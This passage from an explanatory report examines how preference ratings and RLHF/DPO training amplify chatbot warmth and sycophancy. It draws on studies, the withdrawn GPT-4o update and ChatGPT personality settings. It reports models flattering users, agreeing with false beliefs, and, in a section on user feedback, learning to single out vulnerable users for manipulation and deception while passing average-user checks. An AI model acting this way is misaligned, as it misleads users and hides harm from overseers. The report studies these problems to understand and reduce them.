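| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a moral judgement about people who lead insurrections got 63 and 85 |

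The first group makes up 57% of the 44 cases, but that share doesn't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers had already selected cases in which people contradicted themselves. About 80% of the original 683 pairs were reasonably consistent. PRISM's participants also saw several replies side by side, so someone who did have a preference might sensibly rate the same greeting lower next to a better one.

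The second data set, PluriHarms, avoids that problem because people rated how harmful a request was rather than how good a reply was. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

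Such errors don't necessarily cancel out when developers combine many ratings. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers couldn't identify these raters from their background, politics or psychology. They also rejected carelessness as a full explanation, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

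Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many choices are meaningful, especially when one reply is clearly better. They did not test reactions to warmth or flattery, which may be more stable than judgements of harm, since someone who strongly dislikes compliments from a chatbot will probably still dislike them a week later. But when two replies are both good and one is slightly friendlier, people could easily choose between them without caring much which they pick.

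Random choices would distort estimates of how much people disagree. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, when the replies differed, raters picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time and the less agreeable one 41% of the time. If half of all choices were random, they would add 25 percentage points to each side, leaving 34 points of real choices for agreement and 16 against. The people with a real preference would then favour agreement by about two to one, so they would disagree with each other less than if the 59–41 split reflected only real preferences. Random choices would also make it harder to find traits that predict what people like.

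Repeating the same comparison would show how many choices are random, but it would miss another problem the paper describes. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could choose consistently, so their different interpretations would look like a lasting difference in taste. Written explanations, which Community Alignment's raters gave for 44% of their comparisons, could help researchers distinguish differences in interpretation from differences in taste.

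## How training turns a slight preference into a default personality

Training can turn raters' slight preference for warm or agreeable replies into a strong tendency in a chatbot, because it does not reproduce the proportions of their votes. If 55% of raters prefer warm replies and 45% prefer plain ones, the usual training method can produce a chatbot that is warm almost nine times out of ten.

### From votes to replies

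*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual training method. Developers start with a model that can already answer requests, then train it in three steps.

1. The model writes two replies to each request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developers train a reward model to give every reply a score, r. They choose the scores that best fit the votes under the Bradley-Terry formula, in which P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Only the gap between the two scores matters. With no gap, each reply wins half the time.
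3. They train the chatbot to write replies with high scores, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The size of the penalty depends on a number, β. A smaller β lets the chatbot change more.

The chatbot that best balances the score against the penalty follows a simple rule:

new probability of a reply = original probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given request and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the votes to adjust the chatbot without a separate reward model, but aims for the same result.

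Suppose raters compare a warm reply with a plain one that is otherwise just as good, and 55% pick the warm one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the warm reply's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a warm reply by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that started at even odds, warm half the time, would end up warm about 88% of the time.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved that this amounts to raising the raters' shares to the power 1/β, in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, the 55 to 45 split becomes 0.55¹⁰ to 0.45¹⁰. The table shows how often a model that started out warm half the time would be warm after training.

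| Raters who prefer the warm reply | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| 59% | 59% | 97% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters picked the more agreeable of two replies 59% of the time. If the replies differed in no other way, a model trained on those choices with β = 0.1 would give the more agreeable reply 97% of the time.

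The result also depends on how warm the original model was. With a 55% majority and β = 0.1, training would raise the share of warm responses from 10% to 45% in one model, and from 80% to 97% in another.

In real training, replies also differ in accuracy, length and detail, and a plain, correct reply may outscore a warm, incorrect one. Developers also stop training before the chatbot reaches the ideal balance. The 88% is therefore the method's target when replies differ only in warmth, not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

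### What happens to the 45%

Before training, raters who preferred plain replies would have got one half the time, and afterwards they get one only 12% of the time. If everyone's taste is fixed, the share of replies that suit the person reading them rises from 50% to 54% (0.55 × 0.88 + 0.45 × 0.12). A large change in the chatbot's manner therefore produces a small gain in overall satisfaction and leaves the minority worse off.

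With no penalty, the chatbot always gives the reply with the highest score, however narrow its lead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this extreme case, which researchers call preference collapse. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracked DPO training in GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, two small and now dated models. As training went on, the models increasingly favoured the majority's preferred replies. They scored the minority's preferred replies below the alternatives from the start, and the gap widened.

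However, the reward gap is 0.20 whether 45% of raters always prefer plain replies or every rater chooses almost at random. In the first case, almost half of users get replies in a style they consistently dislike, while in the second, no user is much worse off.

Slocum and colleagues point out that exaggerating the majority's view can be useful. Raters in HH-RLHF disagree with each other about 37% of the time, and much of this is probably random error, which training filters out much as a majority vote would. This helps when one of two answers is correct, but it is a poor way to decide how a chatbot should talk to people who want different things.

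Slocum and colleagues propose a method that can keep a chatbot's replies in the same proportions as the votes. But a chatbot that was warm 55% of the time would not satisfy someone who always wants plain replies, and they couldn't predict which kind they would get. To serve both groups well, a chatbot needs some information about who is asking.

### When training makes a chatbot more sycophantic

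The same rule can show when training increases sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a user who has expressed a false belief. The chatbot's possible replies either agree with the belief or correct it. Let p be the share of the original model's replies that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the agreeing replies, and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the β used here.) Training changes the share that agree by

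p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀

Training therefore increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. For the warm and plain replies, p is 0.5, m₁ is 7.4 and m₀ is 1, so the formula gives an increase of 0.38, from 50% to 88%, the same answer as before. Training changes little if the original model almost always corrects the belief or almost always agrees with it, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

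Light training increases agreement when agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. In intense training, a few exceptional replies can matter more than the average. Suppose half of a model's replies correct the user, and each of these scores 0. The other half agree with the user. Nine in ten of those score −0.1, and one in ten scores 0.5, perhaps because it is unusually persuasive. The average agreeing reply scores −0.04, slightly worse than a correction.

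| | Light training (β = 1) | Intense training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ (agreeing replies) | 0.98 | 15.2 |
| m₀ (correcting replies) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of replies that agree afterwards | 49.5% | 94% |

So a reward model that favours correction on average can still teach a chatbot to agree.

Shapira and colleagues also relate the average reward gap to the votes. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting reply, they let P be the proportion of raters who prefer the agreeing one, then average ln(P/(1 − P)) over all pairs. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing replies have the higher average reward exactly when this average is above zero.

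Agreement can win most pairs without meeting this condition. Suppose the agreeing reply gets 55% of the votes in nine pairs but only 10% in a tenth. The nine pairs contribute 0.20 each, or 1.8 in total, and the tenth contributes −2.2, so the average is slightly negative. Raters who usually tolerate flattery but firmly reject the most extreme cases could produce a reward that discourages agreement on average.

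To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

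They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on votes can therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others. Because these questions had correct answers, the 30% to 40% figure may not apply to personal advice, where raters have less reason to prefer a correction.

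Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in such replies is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is not above m₀. If the warm reply in the first example were sycophantic, the penalty would be 0.20, which would exactly cancel the raters' preference. The researchers did not train a chatbot this way. Doing so would require reliably detecting unwarranted agreement, which is hard when a user only hints at a belief.

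### One chatbot trained on many people's ratings

*PRISM-X* shows how this kind of training changes a chatbot's manner and whether people like the result. Kirk and colleagues used the 2023 PRISM ratings to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained on its own preference data. The 530 raters who returned in 2025 then each talked with four unlabelled models side by side.

| Model | How it differed | Chosen after one reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model (out of 100) |
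|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No further training | 22.0% | – |
| Pooled | Trained with DPO on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Individual | Also learned a short code for each person from their own ratings | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Prompted | Had a written description of the user but no further training | 17.7% | −3.61 |

The researchers had another language model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. The two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking. They also scored 0.46 higher for giving specific answers and 0.11 lower for taking clear positions.

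The trained models also wrote longer replies, and each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds that someone would choose it. To separate length from manner, the researchers estimated how each trait was related to ratings among conversations of equal length that scored the same on the other traits. Each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 points for sycophancy and 1.11 for relationship-seeking. Taking clear positions had no detectable association with ratings.

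Multiplying each of these figures by the change in the trait gives a rough idea of the trait's importance. The extra sycophancy would add about 1.1 points, the extra relationship-seeking 0.7 and the extra specificity 2.2. On average, people rated the two trained models about 7 points higher than the other two, so sycophancy and relationship-seeking together could account for about a quarter of the advantage. This assumes the traits caused the higher ratings, which the experiment can't establish because nobody varied them separately. The model may also have agreed more because a conversation was going well.

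Conversation may then amplify the sycophancy that training introduced. When a model was more sycophantic in one turn, the user tended to be slightly more sycophantic in the next, for example by praising the model or seeking its approval. The model also tended to be more sycophantic after the user had been.

The trained models' advantage did not differ detectably between the four kinds of conversation: a topic of the person's choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The preference carried over to emotional wellbeing even though none of the conversations rated for training were set up to be about it. But all four kinds were open-ended chat, so the result doesn't show that people want the same manner when debugging code.

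### Why personal training added so little

Training on each person's own ratings added only 1.46 points out of 100 to the gain from pooled training. This improvement was statistically significant for ratings, but not when people ranked the models after talking to them. In a hypothetical auction, people offered only 10 cents a week more for the individual model than for the pooled one.

Kirk and colleagues did not find that pooled training helped some people and harmed others, or that personal training had a large advantage, as would be expected if people wanted completely opposite things. They suggest that people share many preferences, so training on a diverse group benefits most of its members. One such preference is for specific, fuller answers.

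The small gain is much weaker evidence that people agree about warmth and flattery. The 2023 data contain about 46 ratings per person, spread over roughly five conversations on different subjects. The models had instructions to keep their replies under 50 words, which left little room for a distinctive manner, and nobody had designed the replies to contrast warm with plain or agreeable with critical. A person could strongly dislike flattery and barely show it in their ratings.

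People's choices were also inconsistent, which limits how well any method can predict them. Their scores and rankings of the same conversations with the four models gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time.

The pooled model may already have been partly personalized, because people who want different things often ask different questions. A model can learn to answer a request for comfort warmly and a political question neutrally without knowing who is asking. Kirk and colleagues note that if people came back with the same sorts of questions, the pooled model might already have suited them.

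Finally, the average gain of 1.46 points could hide a minority who benefit much more. The average would be the same if personal training helped one person in five by 7.3 points and did nothing for the rest. It therefore measures how much this method improved on the pooled model, but doesn't show how much people differ.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback changing a chatbot's personality is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's written instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

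OpenAI's update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes had probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

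This example shows how a new reward can have this effect, using invented numbers because OpenAI has not published the real ones. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.10 below a measured one, and a reward based on users' votes scores it 0.20 above. With β = 0.1, training on the main reward alone would take a model that flattered half the time down to 27%. Adding the two rewards puts the flattering reply 0.10 ahead, and training on the sum would take the same model up to 73%.

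Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard test results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two posts, attributes the mistake to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, but a compliment that pleases them the first time may annoy them by the fiftieth, much as the appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots faded over a month. OpenAI also wrote that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

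These posts are OpenAI's explanation of its own error, and nobody outside the company can check how much each change contributed. They show that approval from users in a trial led OpenAI to release a model it soon considered too sycophantic, but not that most users wanted flattery. Users in the trial may have liked the new model for other reasons, such as its memory, and even a modest average preference for it would have made the results look positive.

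OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for holding back a release.

### AI judges in place of raters

Developers sometimes have a language model score replies against written criteria instead of using people's votes. This is faster and cheaper, but the criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that preference data favored agreement only modestly, and they tested this scoring method as another possible source of sycophancy.

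The researchers began with thousands of values that others had found in real conversations with an AI model, and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then asked Claude Opus to write criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

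For each value, the researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, one with criteria that emphasised the value and one with criteria that emphasised its opposite. Each copy wrote several replies to each request, and training made the replies that the judge scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers then tested how often each copy agreed with users when it should have objected.

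| Training criteria | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| The value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| The value's opposite | 36.93% |

The copies trained on the value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained on its opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness (5.98 points). It grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. It was still growing at the end, so longer training might have increased it.

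But the researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. Even with neutral criteria, the model agreed inappropriately about 38% of the time, so the criteria explain only a small part of its sycophancy. The experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding aim such as "be supportive" can teach a chatbot to agree, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training.

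### Personality learned from example replies

Chatbots also learn their manner before reward-based training begins, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on each model, for nine comparisons in all.

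Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The table shows the results for ELEPHANT, the test based on personal advice.

| Model | Before either stage | After example replies | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

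On this test, nearly all of the increase came before preference training. On SycEval, the test with false rebuttals, all three models were most sycophantic before either stage. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many example replies as preference comparisons.

This seriously challenges the idea that votes alone make chatbots sycophantic. It also shows that real training can change a model much less than in the worked example. A model that already agrees most of the time has less room to change, and much of its preference training may concern accuracy or other qualities.

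Votes could still have an indirect influence. Many of the example replies came from more advanced chatbots that had been through preference training, so new models that learn to imitate those replies may pick up a manner that raters once rewarded. Yang and colleagues couldn't test this because the makers of those chatbots have not released their training details. The three models are also much smaller than leading commercial ones.

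Training a chatbot on example replies can change more than its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

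On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was wider when users were sad or mistaken.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| On its own | 7.43 points |
| With a statement that the user was sad | 11.9 points |
| With a false belief | 11 points |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the version trained to be warm sympathises and agrees. Warm chatbots may therefore be most likely to give wrong answers to users who want comfort.

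The researchers tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on the knowledge test. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 6.99 points. Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten to be cold and direct. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on rewritten replies does not in itself make a model much less accurate. Simply instructing models to be warm had an effect similar to that of warm training, but smaller and less consistent.

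However, the researchers counted "validating language" as part of warmth, along with empathy and an informal style, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from teaching the models to validate people rather than from friendliness itself. This would also help reconcile the result with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that they could increase a model's praise with little effect on its agreement with errors. They adjusted one behaviour inside a finished model, whereas training on example replies can teach everything that tends to accompany a warm tone in human writing, including a reluctance to contradict.

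A rater who picks a warm reply only for its tone could contribute to the same problem if the chatbot learns warmth and agreement together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training on examples that separate the two, such as a skilled therapist disagreeing with a client. The reply that sympathises with the freelance designer and then asks about September is another such example. It is not yet known whether enough of these examples would make a chatbot both warm and accurate.

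## What happens when users choose a personality or the model adapts to them

If many people dislike a chatbot's default manner, a company can let each person have a different one. Users can pick a manner from a menu, or the chatbot can adapt its manner using information about them. People who use a menu know they have made a choice and can reverse it. Adaptation takes no effort from users, but they may not notice it, and it may change the chatbot's judgements as well as its tone.

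### Settings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has a default personality and six alternatives. The table summarises OpenAI's description of each one and includes part of its sample answer when asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket.

| Personality | Manner | Can a raccoon learn to use a racket? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | "Technically… maybe" |
| Professional | Formal and precise | It might learn to touch, hold or drag one |
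| Friendly | Warm and chatty, sets out trade-offs | "You could try" |
| Candid | Direct but encouraging, points out risks and gaps | "not really" |
| Quirky | Playful, with jokes and metaphors | It might hold one, but using it is another matter |
| Efficient | Short and plain, with the answer first | "Possible but limited" |
| Cynical | Sarcastic but practical | "technically, you could try" |

According to OpenAI, the choice of personality affects only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. The sample answers broadly agree about raccoons, but someone who reads only the first few words gets a qualified yes from Efficient and a no from Candid.

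The choice can also change how much criticism people get. OpenAI recommends Candid for checking plans and drafts when sugarcoating would get in the way, which implies that other settings may sugarcoat more. But OpenAI doesn't promise that any of the six will agree with users. Both Friendly and Candid should tell the freelance designer about September.

"Neutral" also means something different here than in the experiments. The default's sample reply to a request for a space game begins with "Nice—one-file space romp coming right up" and a rocket emoji.

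The personality doesn't carry over to everything ChatGPT writes. If someone using Friendly asks for code or a draft email, the result should suit the task instead. This fits the evidence that the same person wants less warmth for coding than for personal matters. Saved memories and instructions can also override the personality.

ChatGPT users can also set warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use to More, Default or Less. OpenAI announced these controls on 19 December 2025, about a month after adding the Professional, Candid and Quirky personalities, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI says in *Characteristics in ChatGPT* that the controls change the chatbot's "vibe" but not its capabilities.

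Its own examples are less clear-cut. Asked for job interview tips, the warmer version begins "You've got this" and recommends a few strong stories, practising aloud and curiosity about the team. The less warm version also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. The guidance for less warmth includes an instruction to keep replies equally long and complete, but the guidance for more warmth doesn't. "You've got this" is also slight flattery, since ChatGPT knows nothing about the applicant. These are illustrations rather than tests, but they show how a change of tone can affect what a reply includes.

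Other companies have offered simpler controls. In November 2024 Anthropic added Formal, Concise and Explanatory styles to Claude, and Google let Gemini subscribers save their preferences for later conversations.

### How many people use a personality, and how its habits spread

Few published figures show how much people use chatbot personalities. One is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which investigates why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. It reports that a personality called Nerdy, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses.

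This figure is a share of responses, not people, so heavy users count for more. It also covers only one of several personalities, so the total for all of them must have been higher. People who stay with the default may like it or may never have opened the menu. The 54.6% who picked the sycophantic chatbot in the three-way choice experiment had just tried the alternatives, so menu use is a poor check on that result.

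The investigation also shows that training for one personality can affect people who never chose it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. For this personality, ChatGPT followed a written instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, and OpenAI had rewarded the model during training for doing this well. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to favour replies with creature words.

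OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the instruction as in replies with it. Developers may then train later models on a model's replies, which can spread a habit further. OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, yet GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

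Mentions of goblins are harmless, and the investigation did not look at agreement with users. But if the reward for a supportive personality also favoured agreement, the model could become more agreeable even with people who had chosen Efficient, because the same model produces all the personalities.

### The protests over GPT-5 and GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users complained that GPT-5 was colder and asked for GPT-4o back. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and later that month it made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

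Other users complained that ChatGPT was too flattering or too familiar, rather than too cold. In April 2025, before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", Fortune reported. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, which led to the first check for goblins.

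The protests show that some people cared a great deal about a chatbot's manner, which the choice experiment couldn't show. Campaigning to keep a model, or paying for access to it, is better evidence of a strong preference than a choice made in an experiment.

The protests can't show what share of users felt this way. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so 10,000 people writing angry posts would be 0.002% of them. Satisfied users had no reason to post, and some dissatisfied ones probably left without posting. The posts could have come from a tiny group or from the most vocal members of a large one.

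The 0.1% figure also doesn't measure how many people preferred GPT-4o, because only subscribers could still choose it, and they had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Some early protesters may also have been satisfied with the warmer versions of GPT-5 by then. Even so, 0.1% of several hundred million users is several hundred thousand people.

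It is also unclear how much of the protest was about warmth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in many ways, and people lost a familiar tool without warning. Some had built their work around it, and OpenAI said users wanted time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model. A fairer test would have offered a random sample of users unlabeled warm and plain versions of GPT-5.

### OpenAI's rules on tone and honesty

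OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's summary of an earlier version described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful", and that version allowed the style to be adapted. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, said at the time of an earlier revision that no single set of behaviours would please everyone. The Decoder reported that this revision also aimed to make the models more like "a firm sounding board" than a source of praise.

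The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the detailed style rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations that instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. It may take a side when asked, but should otherwise be objective. Users and developers can change most of the rules, which are defaults.

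The new Spec also covers cases where people's immediate wishes differ from what they would want on reflection. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also warns that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone really wants. Under the Spec, the model should raise the consequences the user has overlooked and leave the decision to them. With the freelance designer, the model would point out the gap in September, then help with the resignation letter if the designer still wants to resign.

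Mowshowitz objects to the Spec treating much of a model's manner as style. The revision removed passages about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which OpenAI described as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz argues that loving humanity is not a style. If kindness is part of good judgement, a company can't let users choose it from a menu as they would emoji use.

Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI says that in its compliance tests, GPT-4o, the model protesters wanted back, scored 72%, while GPT-5 Instant, a version of its replacement, scored 82%. The score combines everything the Spec covers, including tone, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to flattery.

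Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Spec on how the model should use past conversations and memories to interpret a person's intentions and preferences. This may be hard to reconcile with the rule against telling people what they want to hear, because a memory that helps a model interpret what someone wants can also make it more likely to agree with them.

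### Profiles and memories that increase agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on 14 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They used 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with an invented person's doubtful claim. The models answered each message both by itself and with different kinds of text before it, including a one-paragraph profile of the supposed writer and a conversation of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words.

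The table shows how each kind of text changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message on its own.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
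| A long conversation containing personal material, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another person's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding, without a profile | −1.45 |

The models agreed inappropriately with about 22% of the messages when no text was added, and a profile that matched the person increased that rate by about a third. Somebody else's profile had little effect, but personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from another person.

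The profile's effect was positive for all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. On average, it was no smaller for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) than for medium-stakes ones (6.94).

The wording of the message made a larger difference than the profile. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% from people who seemed open to it. A chatbot can therefore adapt to a user within a single message, without any memory. Users may want some of this, but those who discourage objections are also the least likely to be corrected elsewhere in the conversation.

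These figures don't show how often memory makes models agree with real users when they shouldn't, because the people were invented and the researchers wrote the messages to provoke sycophancy. Real memories are also patchier than a tidy profile and may include requests for criticism. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence than the rates, because every model answered the same messages. It also fits an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that models agreed more when they had memory profiles or past interactions.

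A company could reduce the problem by withholding the profile from the model when a user asks for a factual check, or by storing only details that affect the task. Remembering that someone is vegetarian helps a chatbot suggest recipes, but it shouldn't change what the chatbot says about whether a diet cures cancer.

### Models trained to share a group's opinions

A developer can also adapt a model to a group by training it on the group's opinions. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined how this training affects a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. They used three methods to adapt each of four small models to each of 13 American groups, producing 156 versions. The groups were defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status.

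In the most effective method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the researchers trained a model on survey questions to prefer replies that argued for the group's most common answer. They then tested the models on factual questions and on personal conflicts in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The tests did not reveal the user's group, so any change in behaviour came from the training, not from the model responding to a particular user.

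The training changed the models' responses to all users. Training on Democrats' opinions made three of the four models validate the writers of the Reddit posts more than before, while training on Republicans' opinions made all four validate them less. But the models trained on Democrats' opinions were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it.

Opposite changes like these can cancel out in a single sycophancy score. Across all 156 versions, the average change was twice as large when measured by size alone as when increases and decreases offset each other. A company that checked only that score could miss that a model had become gentler in tone but quicker to give up a right answer.

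The study doesn't show that Democrats want more validation than Republicans, since the training data recorded opinions on public questions, not preferences about chatbots. A model that has learned a group's view of family duty may also judge a family quarrel differently without flattering the user more. The model was much smaller than the leading ones, and each version was trained only once, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance.

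The side effects of adapting a model to a group also depended on the training method. Zhao and colleagues compared DPO with training only on the preferred replies, using the same data. DPO matched the group's opinions better in 83% of comparisons and changed the models' tone much less.

### Learning which users are receptive

Training on users' feedback creates a different risk, because the model can learn which people reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who gave such behaviour positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them, while behaving appropriately with the others.

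Such a small group can matter because reward-based training adjusts the probability of each reply separately for each context. Suppose 2% of users score a flattering reply 1 point higher than a plain one, while the other 98% score it 0.5 points lower. The table shows how often a model that flatters half the time before training would flatter after training with β = 0.1.

| | Vulnerable users | Other users | All users |
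|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't tell them apart | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| The model can tell them apart | Over 99.99% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

If the model can't tell users apart, the majority's dislike of flattery also protects the vulnerable minority. If it can, it flatters them almost every time, but the overall rate of flattery stays so low that a test on a random sample of users might not raise concern.

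Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where they sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Simulated users are probably easier to tell apart than real ones, and companies combine user feedback with other rewards. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that ordinary models already respond to signs that someone doesn't want to be challenged. A company that trains on thumbs-up votes therefore needs to check how its chatbot treats the most receptive users as well as the average user.

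### The dispute over giving people what they like

Adults can ask a friend for encouragement instead of advice, and there seems to be little reason they should need a company's approval to ask a chatbot for it. A single default personality also imposes somebody's taste on everyone else. Support can be valuable in itself, as isolated users of r/ChatGPT said in defense of ChatGPT's validation. It can also have practical benefits, since more people found the embassy with the friendly version of the NAVI chatbot than with the direct one.

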